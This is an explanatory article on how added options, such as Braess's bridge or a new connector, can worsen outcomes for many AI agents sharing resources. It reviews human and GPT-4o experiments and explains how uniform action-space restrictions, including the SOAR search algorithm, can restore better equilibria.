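# Restricting what AI agents may do in order to prevent collective losses

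## How one extra option can leave every agent worse off

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, for example to search the web, edit files, send messages or place orders. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it. As operators deploy more agents, those agents share the same web services, computing clusters, charging stations and markets. Each agent works on its own user's task, and an action that speeds up that task can slow down everyone else's.

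Operators and service providers already restrict what agents may do, mostly to stop a single agent from doing damage on its own, such as deleting a database or leaking a customer's records. A restriction is a rule or technical limit that removes some of the actions open to an agent. Restrictions might also prevent a less familiar harm, one that no single agent causes and that arises because many agents each make a sensible choice. The standard example is Braess's paradox, named after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess. In 1968 he showed that a new road can lengthen every driver's journey, even though no driver has to use it and every driver picks the quickest route. A small version with 18 travellers introduces most of the ideas needed here.

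### The 18-agent road game

The game comes from a laboratory experiment with human subjects in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009). *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) adapted it for language models, and the numbers below follow that version. Eighteen agents travel from an origin O to a destination D through either point L or point R. Costs can be read as minutes.

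| Road | Cost to each agent on it |
|---|---|
| O to L | 10 × number of agents on the road |
| L to D | 210 |
| O to R | 210 |
| R to D | 10 × number of agents on the road |
| L to R (the bridge, closed at first) | 0 |

An agent's action space is the set of things it can do in a given situation. With the bridge closed, each agent can take either the upper route O–L–D or the lower route O–R–D. If 9 agents take each route, every agent has a cost of 10 × 9 + 210 = 300. An agent that switched alone would be the tenth on the other route, and its cost would rise to 310. The 9–9 split is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs, which here are their costs with the sign reversed, so at this equilibrium it is 18 × (−300) = −5,400.

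Opening the bridge adds a third route, O–L–R–D, to every agent's action space. An agent that switches to it from the upper route still shares the road to L with eight others (90), crosses the bridge (0), and becomes the tenth agent on the road from R to D (100). Its total falls from 300 to 190. The newcomer raises the total for each of the nine agents on the lower route to 310, and they have the same reason to cross. Once all 18 agents use the bridge, each has a total of 10 × 18 + 10 × 18 = 360. An agent that returns alone to the upper route still shares the road to L with the other 17 (180) and then adds 210, for a total of 390. Returning alone to the lower route also gives 390. So all 18 stay on the bridge, each with a total 60 higher than before it opened. If someone closes it, each agent's total returns to 300.

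Taking the bridge replaces a road that costs 210 with one that can never cost more than 180, so it lowers an agent's cost by at least 30 whatever the others do. Goodyear and colleagues call the bridge weakly dominant, but with these costs it is strictly dominant. An agent that foresaw the congestion would therefore still cross, and so would one that trusted the other 17 to stay off.

From here on, "Braess-like loss" refers to this outcome, in which every agent's equilibrium payoff falls because of an added option that each agent has reason to use. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, put it in the same family as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed. Oesterle and Sharon, in *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory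 Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, give an example with no roads and only two players, who each choose among three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. A player who picks *b* gets 5 if the other does not, and 1 if both do. If one picks *a* and the other *c*, both get 2. In all other cases, a player gets 0. Both therefore pick *b* and get 1. If *b* is forbidden to both, they can settle on *a* and *c* and get 2 each.

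It is harder to say how often real networks behave like this. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) calls the paradox neither rare nor anomalous under realistic assumptions and says researchers have observed it in New York, Boston and Seoul. The evidence is uneven. Traffic improved when New York and Seoul closed roads, though some drivers may have given up the trip, and the Boston result comes from a model of the street network. Milchtaich (2006) proved that the paradox cannot arise in a network built only by joining roads end to end or side by side. Adding a third road straight from O to D could therefore never cause it, but adding a cross-link that lets everyone take both congestible roads in one trip can.

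### Why a lone decision-maker is safe

A new option can't leave a single decision-maker worse off if considering it takes no time or effort, because the old best choice is still available. If only one agent travelled, the bridge would cut its cost from 220 to 20. If a dispatcher chose routes for all 18 agents, the bridge would also help a little. Sending two, three or four agents across it and splitting the rest as evenly as possible would reduce the total cost from 5,400 to 5,360, which matters for quotas.

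So the bridge improves the network, and the loss comes from how the 18 agents separately choose to use it. An agent can decline to cross, but it cannot avoid the traffic that the others add to its route. If it stays on the upper route while the other 17 cross, it pays 390, which is 90 more than it paid before the bridge existed.

### How large the loss can get

The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the ratio of total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. With the bridge closed, it is exactly 1 because the 9–9 split is both the equilibrium and the best arrangement. With the bridge open, it is 6,480 / 5,360, or about 1.21.

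Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the average travel time under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average when the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic and each agent is a negligible part of the whole. Braess's network reaches this limit. In their example, each trip takes 3/2 units of time before the link opens and 2 afterwards, while the lowest possible average stays at 3/2.

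A short calculation shows where 4/3 comes from. Let *f* be the traffic on a road at equilibrium, *g* the traffic on it under the best arrangement, and *af* + *b* its cost per traveller at equilibrium. All traffic at equilibrium already uses the cheapest routes. If costs stayed frozen at their equilibrium level, then, no rearrangement could lower the total:

Σ *f*(*af* + *b*) ≤ Σ *g*(*af* + *b*)

The right-hand side exceeds the actual total for the best arrangement, Σ *g*(*ag* + *b*), by Σ *ag*(*f* − *g*). Since *g*(*f* − *g*) is at most *f*²/4 for any *g*, this excess is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, which means it is at most 4/3 of the best total.

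Two conditions in that theorem matter for AI agents. One is that each agent is negligibly small. The argument above no longer holds with eighteen agents, because one agent switching roads noticeably adds to the load on the road it joins. *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) showed that with finitely many agents and linear costs, the ceiling rises to 5/2. When all *N* agents have the same options, it is (5*N* − 2)/(2*N* + 1), or about 2.38 for 18 agents. These are worst cases over all such games, and the road game is far below them.

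The other condition is linearity, and losing it is more serious. Suppose there are two parallel roads, one that always takes 1 unit of time and one that takes *x*²⁰, where *x* is the share of traffic using it. Everybody takes the second road, and the trip takes 1 unit. Moving just a tenth of them to the first road would cut the average to about 0.21, so the price of anarchy is above 4.7, and it grows without limit as the power increases. A server close to saturation is more like this road than like one that adds 10 minutes per traveller, because a few more requests sharply increase waiting times. Roughgarden and Tardos show that, for any continuous travel time that does not fall with traffic, the equilibrium total is no worse than the best total for twice as much traffic. Carissimo and colleagues incorrectly cite this as an upper bound of 2 on the price of anarchy, because the result compares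 the equilibrium with a network carrying double the load.

### Roads, servers and tools

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, defines a deployed agent's action space by its tools. ChatGPT, for example, can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a tool for it, or has given the agent a browser or a code-execution tool along with the necessary credentials. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to outside services, and separated "action" tools, which change something, from those that read data or reason about it. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in total use, as measured by downloads, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads show which tools people installed rather than how often agents called them.

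What agents can do varies a good deal by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents. Browser agents click, type and navigate. Agents that run in a terminal edit files and execute commands, while those sold to businesses mostly work through connectors to customer databases and update the records there. Twenty of the 30 support MCP, so giving many of them a new option can be as simple as adding a server to a list.

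A list of tools still leaves out messages and frequency, which both affect what agents do to each other. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models messages separately, with a function that sets, for each pair of agents and each moment, whether one may write to the other. Frequency matters because a traveller in the road game makes one trip per round, but a deployed agent may send one request or ten thousand. A cap on calls therefore shrinks an agent's action space even if its tools stay the same.

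For AI agents, the equivalent of a road is any resource that gets slower or scarcer as more agents use it. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives the examples of hospital monitors and infusion pumps on a single wireless channel, electric vehicles at charging slots, and autonomous cars at an intersection. Huang and colleagues have agents compete for cheap hours on graphics processors, and Stein adds websites and phone lines built for human users.

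An exact copy of the road game is easy to build from such parts. Suppose 18 agents each have to retrieve some documents and then analyse them. They share one server for retrieval and another for analysis, and a stage done on a server takes 10 seconds multiplied by the number of agents using that server. An agent can also do either stage on its own slow machine, which takes 210 seconds. At first the two servers are incompatible, so each agent uses one of them and does the other stage itself. With 9 agents on each server, every job takes 300 seconds. Then somebody publishes a connector that passes documents from one server to the other. All 18 agents install it, and every job takes 360 seconds. The connector works correctly, each agent is serving its user as well as it can, and no operator would gain by removing the connector from its own agent alone.

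This is a constructed case. In March 2026 Stein judged that structural risks from large numbers of agents, such as the flooding of public websites, were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised. Language models also do not reliably play the road game as the theory predicts. Goodyear and colleagues found that much depends on how the prompt describes earlier rounds.

### Three failures that need different remedies

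In a Braess-like loss, no agent gains by switching alone, yet all of them would gain if the option disappeared for everyone. Better information doesn't help these agents, because each is already making its best choice. Someone has to remove the option or make it less attractive. A 110-minute delay on the bridge would be enough to keep a 9–9 split in place, since the first agent to cross would then take 190 + 110 = 300 minutes and gain nothing. Agents can also crowd a resource without suffering a Braess-like loss, and the cure for one kind of crowding can make another worse.

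Overload is simpler and can happen without an added option causing it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that each decide, at every step, whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity *C*, and defines overload as total requests exceeding *C*. If seven cars want two charging slots at once, five must wait, and closing one of the roads to the station doesn't change that. Huang and colleagues list a version of this, "competitive resource overreach", among the risks they simulate. Adding capacity or limiting how many agents ask at the same time helps.

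Johnson ran a contest in which seven agents built on small language models requested a limited resource, and found that the outcome depended on the ratio of capacity to population. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, populations that mixed different models and adapted to experience overloaded it more than simpler ones did. With room for only one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson reads this as a warning about sophistication, but the comparison is not quite even. The population that did best under scarcity was a baseline of independent coin flips, with the probability of a request set to exactly *C*/*N*, capacity divided by the number of agents. The language-model agents never saw the capacity. The result therefore supports limiting requests to what the resource can serve at least as much as it supports Johnson's warning.

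The remaining failure is miscoordination, which is not an equilibrium. With the bridge closed again, suppose 17 agents take one route and 1 takes the other, a split that appears in a sample prompt printed by Goodyear and colleagues. The 17 pay 380 each and the other agent pays 220. Any of the 17 could switch alone and pay 230, so game theory predicts that this split should not last. Such splits can last, however. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports groups of 50 agents that stayed crowded on one of two equal roads, although at a 47–3 split a switcher would have saved 69 minutes. Agents can also err in the other direction, as described in the title of *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026).

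Similarity among agents is probably one contributor. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on three families of models, and similar models that read the same message may well make the same choice. The bridge would leave 18 quite different agents just as badly off, because they all have the same incentive, but a 17–1 split is hard to reach unless agents think alike or copy one another. The remedy is to make them choose differently, by assigning routes, giving them different information, or having each toss a coin. In the two-route game, tossing coins gives an average cost of 305, compared with the ideal 300.

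Removing options is the wrong way to fix miscoordination such as the 17–1 split. If a regulator closed the crowded route, all 18 agents would take the other one, at a cost of 390 each. Miscoordination also limits the benefit of closing the bridge, because the agents reach a cost of 300 each only if they divide evenly. If they split 17–1, their total cost is 6,680, compared with 6,480 when the bridge was open.

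## Whether AI agents actually fall into the loss

The bridge causes its full loss only when agents split fairly evenly between the routes while it is closed and crowd onto it once it opens. People do both, but language models sometimes do only one, in which case closing the bridge would have a different effect.

### How people play the game

Rapoport and colleagues paid six groups of 18 students to play 40 rounds with the bridge and 40 without it. Three groups began with the bridge closed and three with it open, and the order made no difference. With the bridge closed, an average of 9.02 players took one route and 8.98 the other. With it open, an average of 14.82 crossed it, including early rounds in which some players were still trying the other routes. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) reports that by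 round 40 every player in all six groups was crossing.

Aoki and colleagues ran the game again with 144 Japanese students in eight groups. After 40 rounds without the bridge, they showed the students the network with the bridge and asked which of the two they would rather play next. Of the 144 students, 83 chose the bridge. All eight groups then played 40 rounds with it, and every student earned less than before. In the control groups, the average cost of a trip rose from about 304 to about 353, close to the predicted 300 and 360. When the experimenters asked again, only 10 students still wanted the bridge. Most had not foreseen the loss, and they could end it only by abandoning the bridge together.

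Whether the bridge helps or harms also depends on the number of players. Aoki and colleagues point out that with 10 players instead of 18, the bridge helps everyone, lowering the cost of each trip from 260 to 200. At 14 players it makes no difference, and above 14 it raises the cost. A shared tool could therefore pass a trial with 10 agents and still slow everyone down when 18 use it.

The effect also occurs on a larger network. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, had 180 students choose among six routes for 60 rounds and then among four. At equilibrium the two extra routes raise the cost of a trip from 190 to 240, but the groups still converged on those routes.

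### Eighteen copies of GPT-4o

Goodyear and colleagues replaced the students with 18 copies of GPT-4o (the August 2024 version). The copies played 40 rounds, with separate runs for the two networks. Each copy received instructions adapted from the human experiment, which listed the cost of every road and told it to maximise its own payoff. It reasoned step by step before choosing a route.

A language model remembers nothing between calls, so every prompt has to contain the history of the game. The experimenters varied this history in three ways:

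- It was either the full chat, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a summary listing the result of each round.
- It gave either the agent's payoffs or its regret, meaning the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned on the best route, given what the others did.
- It covered either the agent's own choices only or also the number of agents on each route.

This makes eight formats. The bridge counts in the table come from Goodyear and colleagues. The two cost columns follow from their route counts and how much those counts varied.

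| History in the prompt | Agents on the bridge (of 18) | Cost per agent, bridge closed | Cost per agent, bridge open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 359 | 349 |
| Full chat, payoffs, own choices | 8.25 | 358 | 325 |
| Full chat, regret, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 350 | 329 |
| Full chat, regret, own choices | 17.52 | 371 | about 355 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.88 | 314 | 319 |
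| Summary, payoffs, own choices | 15.90 | 306 | 347 |
| Summary, regret, everyone's choices | 17.36 | 310 | 356 |
| Summary, regret, own choices | 17.71 | 306 | 358 |
| Equilibrium | 18 | 300 | 360 |

Between about a quarter and nearly all of the agents cross the bridge, depending on the format of their history, even though the model, roads and goal stay the same. More agents cross when the history is a summary, when it reports regret, and when it leaves out the others' choices. This holds in all twelve comparisons that change one of these features and keep the other two fixed. In the most extreme format, only about a dozen of the 720 trips in a run avoided the bridge, so nearly all the agents must have crossed almost from the start.

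Goodyear and colleagues also ran two standard learning algorithms, multiplicative weights and EXP3, which gradually shift probability towards routes that have done well. Both averaged about 13.8 on the bridge, a little below the human average. All of these averages include the rounds spent learning.

Regret probably has such a strong effect because the agent doesn't have to compare the routes itself. An agent on the bridge always has a regret of zero, and an agent on either ordinary route always has a regret of at least 30, so the bridge stands out in the history after a few rounds. Raw payoffs are harder to interpret because they vary with what the other 17 agents did. Goodyear and colleagues found that agents who saw only payoffs tended to reason about the risk of congestion instead.

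The formats that brought these agents closest to individually rational play also brought them closest to the full collective loss. With the bridge open, agents shown summaries, their regret and only their own choices paid 358 each, almost the full 360. An engineer who wanted an agent to serve its user well would have good reason to choose such a format, because it gives the agent a short summary and clear feedback on what it should have done.

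### Avoiding the bridge is not the same as avoiding the loss

The agents in the first row still fell into the loss, although most of them stayed off the bridge. They paid about 349 each, because those who stayed off it switched together from one ordinary route to the other instead of dividing evenly between the two. If 4.74 agents had crossed in every round and the rest had divided evenly, each would have paid about 298, slightly less than with the bridge closed.

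The same swings occurred with the bridge closed. In that network, the average cost per agent is 300 + (10/9)*d*², where *d* is how far the number on either route is from 9. Goodyear and colleagues report that in the full-chat formats, the emptier route held only about 15% of the agents on average, or 2.7 of 18, so *d* averaged 6.3 and the cost averaged at least 344. The table uses the spread printed beside each route count. They label it a standard error, but a value of about 7 makes sense only as variation from round to round. If so, the four full-chat formats cost between 350 and 371 with the bridge closed, about as much as the Braess equilibrium.

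Opening the bridge lowered costs for those agents by between 10 and 33 each. Even in the format where an average of 17.52 agents crossed, which is close to the bad equilibrium, closing the bridge would have left them worse off. The summary formats show the loss that theory predicts. Opening the bridge raised each agent's cost by between 40 and 52 in three of the four formats, and by about 5 in the fourth. Goodyear and colleagues describe the same pattern in their payoff data: summaries raised earnings on the two-route network and generally lowered them once the bridge was there.

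One explanation is that the agents are similar, which makes an even split hard to reach but does not stop them from finding the bridge. Goodyear and colleagues observed that full-chat agents often looked only at the previous round. Some correctly predicted that the others would leave a crowded route, but then left it too.

There is also little sign that the agents who avoided the bridge were cooperating. Goodyear and colleagues summarise the reasoning of one agent from each of the eight formats in the last round of one run. In the format with the fewest crossings, the agent avoided every route that began with the busy road to L and took the lower route because nobody else had been on it. Another agent worried that the bridge would fill up if everyone thought alike. None of the summaries mentions sparing the other drivers. Eight agents are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that the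 agents avoided the bridge through misjudgement, which a better model might not repeat.

People and GPT-4o responded to information in opposite ways. When Gisches and Rapoport told players only about their own route, they moved to the bad equilibrium more slowly than players who saw everyone's choices, and earned 11.3% more while the extra routes were open. GPT-4o crossed more when it saw only its own choices. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different route networks, but it is a reason not to assume that a remedy that works on drivers will work on language models.

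### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, gives a cleaner test because the experimenter sets each agent's exact goal. In *D3C* (first posted in 2020), Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) simulated four drivers whose trip takes 65 minutes without a shortcut and 80 with it. When each driver adjusted its route choices to shorten its own trip, the drivers ended up with 80-minute trips.

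The researchers then let the drivers change their goals. Each driver could transfer part of its loss to the others, so that everyone minimised a mix of their own and other drivers' travel times. These transfers did not themselves change the sum of the losses. The drivers started almost entirely selfish, kept their mix while their losses were falling, and changed it when losses rose. With the shortcut still open, they came close to the lowest possible total travel time. The method requires every agent to report its losses and accept a share of everyone else's, and operators whose agents compete for the same servers have no obvious reason to agree to that.

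Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025), in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, went further and gave all agents a single goal. The paper appeared online in December 2025, but its newest references date from 2001, so it belongs to the early history of the subject. Its agents are routers that forward data packets, and each router's reward depends on the travel time of every packet in the network. When six packets split evenly over two paths, each has a travel time of 83. An added link raises this to 92 at the selfish equilibrium. The routers in effect behaved like a single dispatcher, learning to leave the link unused and keeping the travel time at 83.

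Selfish agents that learn imperfectly fall between these extremes. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* simulates 200 such agents on a Braess network, with 100 starting at each of two points. Each agent estimates the cost of every route, updates the estimate for the route it has just taken, and mostly takes the route with the lowest estimate. The new link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400. When all agents learned at the same speed, the total settled between these two values, so they suffered part of the loss.

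When one group learned faster than the other, the slower group had longer trips, and the gap was widest when the speeds differed by a factor of five. The total loss was about the same as before. If something similar holds for deployed agents, an average over all users would not show that users with slower-adapting agents bear more of the loss.

The same researchers also modelled the Amsterdam metro, where the paradox does not arise. Both extensions they considered, one already built and one hypothetical, lower the total cost at equilibrium, and the equilibrium is also the best arrangement.

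### Newer models and deployed agents

GPT-4o is several generations old, and Goodyear and colleagues named reasoning models as the next thing to test. No one appears to have published a repeat of the bridge game with a 2026 model. Related experiments give conflicting hints about what a repeat would show.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to equilibrium in two games, one about sharing network resources and one about firms choosing how much to produce. They cooperated when the prompts covered several rounds and the agents' interests were not wholly opposed. Agents that behaved this way in the road game might stay off the bridge. The paper warns that its results depend on the prompt and the model.

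*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents which update their beliefs about the others, and learn to respond to them, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game. Despite the title, agents in the road game would still suffer the loss if they settled on the equilibrium of a single round, where all 18 cross. Endless repetition also allows better equilibria, in which each agent stays off the bridge because the others would start crossing if it did. When the last round is known, as in the 40-round experiment, that threat is no longer credible, and the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats has everyone crossing every time.

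The software around the model may matter as much as the model. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to represent travellers on three standard road networks, though not to test the paradox. When the model revised its own route probabilities each day, traffic mostly kept oscillating for all 50 days. When the model only named the routes to use more, and a fixed formula shifted the probabilities in ever smaller steps, traffic quickly settled near equilibrium. On a network with a harmful link, this steadier design would presumably produce the loss more reliably.

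All these games are much simpler than real deployments. The GPT-4o agents knew how many others were playing and what every road cost. They made the same trip 40 times with the same 17 other agents, could not message each other, and shared one model and one prompt format. The bridge game is a textbook example, so a newer model might recognise it and act on what it has read about it. Deployed agents lack most of the information the GPT-4o agents had, but they may not need it. An operator that tries a new connector before the others do would see its own agent's jobs finish sooner, even if it knew nothing about the other users.

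Nobody seems to have published a measurement of a Braess-like loss among deployed agents. The nearest evidence concerns other failures, such as the crowding that Ezaki and colleagues found on two equal roads and the overload in Johnson's contest, both in simulations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses how agents exhaust a shared resource. It relies on hypothetical deployments, such as a team of agents drawing on one daily pool of credits, and on an experiment in which language models used up a resource they could have sustained.

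To show a Braess-like loss, a provider would have to switch the suspect option off for all agents at once, keep the number of jobs steady, and find that the jobs finished sooner. A slow server would not be enough evidence, since ordinary overload also slows servers. The GPT-4o results suggest that the provider should also check how agents divide among the remaining options, because with some prompt formats jobs would take longer in the same test.

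## How banning an action changes where agents end up

Closing the bridge works, at least in theory, because the 18 agents then settle into a better outcome. Removing a different option might lead them to a worse one. Oesterle and Sharon built a small formal model that helps distinguish these cases before anyone imposes a ban.

### The restricted game

In a game where every agent has the same action space *A*, a restriction is a subset *R* of *A* containing the actions that remain allowed. The restricted game has the same agents and payoffs, but every agent must choose from *R*. In this model, a ban is a hard restriction, which makes an action impossible, as when a server refuses a request.

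The restriction is uniform, meaning every agent gets the same *R*. If designers could restrict agents individually, they could dictate the outcome by allowing each agent only one action, leaving no game to analyse.

A game may have several equilibria, and the designer can't choose which one the agents reach. Oesterle and Sharon therefore judge a restriction by its worst case:

*S*(*R*) = the lowest social welfare at any equilibrium of the restricted game

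The designer looks for the *R* with the highest *S*(*R*). The definition counts only pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises, so the agents are guaranteed to do at least this well only if they reach a pure equilibrium.

Oesterle and Sharon's two-player game has three actions, so it is easy to try every restriction. Action *b* earns 5 against *a* or *c* but only 1 against another *b*, while *a* and *c* earn 2 each against each other. The game has the same structure as the 18-agent road game, with *b* as the bridge and *a* and *c* as the upper and lower routes.

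| Actions still allowed | Payoff to each player at equilibrium | Same restriction in the road game: cost to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 360 |
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 360 |
| *b*, *c* | 1 | 360 |
| *b* | 1 | 360 |
| *a*, *c* | 2 | 300 |
| *a* | 0 | 390 |
| *c* | 0 | 390 |

Forbidding only *b* doubles social welfare from 2 to 4. Of the other five restrictions, three leave it unchanged and two lower it. Restricting each player separately could raise the total to 5, by allowing one player only *b* and the other only *a*, but then one player would get all 5 and the other nothing.

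### Which bans can help at all

The three useless restrictions in the table all leave *b* in place, and *b* is what both players choose at the bad equilibrium. Oesterle and Sharon prove that this is a general rule. A ban can raise the target only if it removes at least one action that agents use in the current worst equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. Call the worst equilibrium *x*, and suppose that a ban leaves in place every action that agents use in *x*. The agents can then still play *x*.
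2. Before the ban, no agent could gain by switching alone from its action in *x* to any other action.
3. The ban adds no actions and changes no payoffs. Any switch that is still possible was possible before, and it didn't pay then either.
4. So *x* is still an equilibrium, with the same social welfare as before.
5. The worst equilibrium of the restricted game is therefore no better than *x*, and the target has not risen.

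If several equilibria tie for worst, a ban has to break all of them.

Banning an action that nobody uses can do harm, because that action may be what keeps a bad outcome from lasting. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both use a new protocol, 1 if both use an old one, and 0 if their protocols differ. Either can also use a converter, which earns 2 against the old protocol and 0 otherwise. An agent that faces a converter earns 1 with the new protocol and 0 with the old one. The only pure equilibrium has both agents on the new protocol, with the converter idle. If the converter is banned, staying on the old protocol together also becomes an equilibrium, and the target falls from 6 to 2.

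A ban only removes combinations of actions, so it can never improve on the best total that was possible before. It can only help by moving the equilibrium closer to that total. In the road game, closing the bridge cuts the total cost from 6,480 to 5,400, close to the lowest possible total of 5,360.

### What the ban leaves the agents to sort out

After a ban on *b*, the two players get 2 each only if one picks *a* and the other picks *c*. They have no basis in the game for deciding who picks which. If each tosses a coin, they pick the same action half the time and get 0, so each gets 1 on average. This is also an equilibrium, because *a* and *c* have the same expected payoff against a player who tosses a coin. Oesterle and Sharon's target leaves it out because it is not a pure equilibrium. If random choices are included, the worst equilibrium gives each player 1 both before and after the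 ban, so the ban no longer guarantees an improvement.

Two copies of the same language model could do even worse. If they reason alike and both pick *a*, each gets 0, which is less than before the ban. Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that uniform restrictions are unlikely to be enough in games where agents must choose differently from one another.

With more agents, choosing by coin toss adds much less to each agent's cost, because random choices roughly balance out. In the 18-agent game with the bridge closed, it adds only 5, far less than the GPT-4o agents that saw their full chat history added by switching routes together. A designer who bans an option for such agents may also have to give them a way to divide the remaining options among themselves.

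### Two firms and a cap on output

Many decisions are about how much of something to do: how many requests to send, or how much bandwidth to take. Oesterle and Sharon's example is a Cournot game, the standard economic model of firms that compete by choosing quantities. Two firms make the same product. The price is 120 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 12 to make. A firm that makes *q*₁ units while its rival makes *q*₂ therefore earns

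*q*₁ × (108 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

For a given *q*₂, this profit is zero at *q*₁ = 0 and at *q*₁ = 108 − *q*₂, and it peaks halfway between them, at 54 − *q*₂/2. At equilibrium both firms produce at this peak, so *q* = 54 − *q*/2, which gives *q* = 36. The price is then 48, and each firm earns 36 on each of its 36 units, or 1,296 in total.

Each firm produces more than is best for the two together, because an extra unit also lowers the price of everything its rival sells. If the firms acted as one, they would choose the combined output *Q* that maximises their combined profit, *Q* × (108 − *Q*), which is 54 units, or 27 each. A regulator can achieve this by capping each firm's output at 27. Whatever its rival produces within the cap, a firm's profit keeps rising with its own output until at least 40.5 units, so both firms produce exactly 27. The price rises to 66, and each firm earns 54 on each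 of its 27 units, or 1,458 in total. This is 12.5% more than before, but only the firms gain. Social welfare in this game leaves out the buyers, who now pay 66 instead of 48.

The cap is attractive to each firm mainly because it binds the other. An exempt firm whose rival kept to 27 units would make 40.5 units and earn about 1,640, while the rival's profit would drop to about 1,094.

A cap of 36 or more does nothing, as proved above, because it leaves the equilibrium output available. Any cap between 18 and 36 raises both firms' profits, which peak at a cap of 27. At a cap of 18, each firm earns 1,296, the same as with no cap, and a lower cap leaves both worse off.

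Software that learns by trial and error can reach the same equilibrium as the textbook firms. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2020) proves this for agents that use policy gradient, a learning method that repeatedly makes small changes to an agent's behaviour to raise its reward. These agents converge to the equilibrium if the price falls in a straight line with output or if there are only two agents. Both conditions hold here, so 36 units each is a reasonable forecast for two such learners without a cap.

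### Searching for the best ban

A firm that can make any quantity from 0 to 108 has infinitely many actions, so nobody can try every restriction. Oesterle and Sharon's search algorithm, SOAR (Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor), uses the rule about worst equilibria to skip most of them. It works as follows:

1. Start with no ban. Find the worst equilibrium and record its social welfare as the best result so far.
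2. For each action that an agent uses in that equilibrium, create a new restriction by cutting a small interval around the action out of the allowed set.
3. Find the worst equilibrium under each new restriction. If its social welfare beats the best result so far, record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new restriction, skipping any that have come up before, until no allowed actions remain.
5. Return the restriction with the best result.

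The search can ignore cuts elsewhere because a ban that spares all the actions in the current worst equilibrium can't improve on it.

In the Cournot game, SOAR first bans a narrow range of outputs around 36. One firm then settles just below the banned range and the other just above it. Further bans widen the range until it runs from 27 to 54, and both firms can then settle at 27. If its rival makes 27, a firm would profit most by making 40.5, which is banned. Because 40.5 is exactly halfway between 27 and 54, and profit falls equally on both sides of it, the firm gains nothing by moving up to 54.

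This gap removes 25% of the actions (27 of the 108 units of range), while a cap at 27 removes 75%. Oesterle and Sharon prefer the least restrictive ban among those that work equally well, so by their measure the gap is better. In practice, though, the cap is probably better. When the gap ends at exactly 54, a firm whose rival makes 27 earns the same from making 27 or 54, so there is another equilibrium in which one firm makes 54 and the other 27. Their combined profit is then 2,187, less than the 2,592 they earned with no ban. Oesterle and Sharon include this tie in their list of cases but still call the equilibrium at 27 unique. Extending the gap slightly past 54 removes the bad equilibrium.

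Even then, agents that learn in small steps could get stuck. Suppose the gap ends at 55 and one firm starts above it. The firm lowers its output to 55 and stops there because every slightly smaller quantity is banned, so it never tries 27. Its rival settles at 26.5, and together they earn about 2,160. A cap avoids this problem because it allows no quantities above its limit.

### What SOAR needs and what it found

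Oesterle and Sharon prove that SOAR finds an optimal restriction if the cuts are small enough and several assumptions hold:

- Each action is a single number, and the ban consists of a finite set of intervals.
- Every restricted game has at least one pure equilibrium.
- A subroutine, which they call an oracle, can find the worst equilibrium under any restriction.

The road game has a pure equilibrium because, as Goodyear and colleagues note, it is a potential game, which means that a single number, the potential, falls whenever an agent switches to a route that is better for it. There are finitely many arrangements, so the switching must stop, and wherever it stops is an equilibrium. Closing a road removes some possible switches but doesn't change the potential, so the same argument works for every set of closures that leaves a route open. Other games have no such guarantee, and a ban may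 leave the agents with no stable outcome in pure actions.

The oracle is the more demanding assumption. In a small payoff table, a computer can find the pure equilibria by checking each cell, but the problem gets much harder once agents may randomise. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has any equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a given action, even with two players in identical positions. No one knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A designer would have to solve this problem to confirm that no equilibrium still relied on some harmful action.

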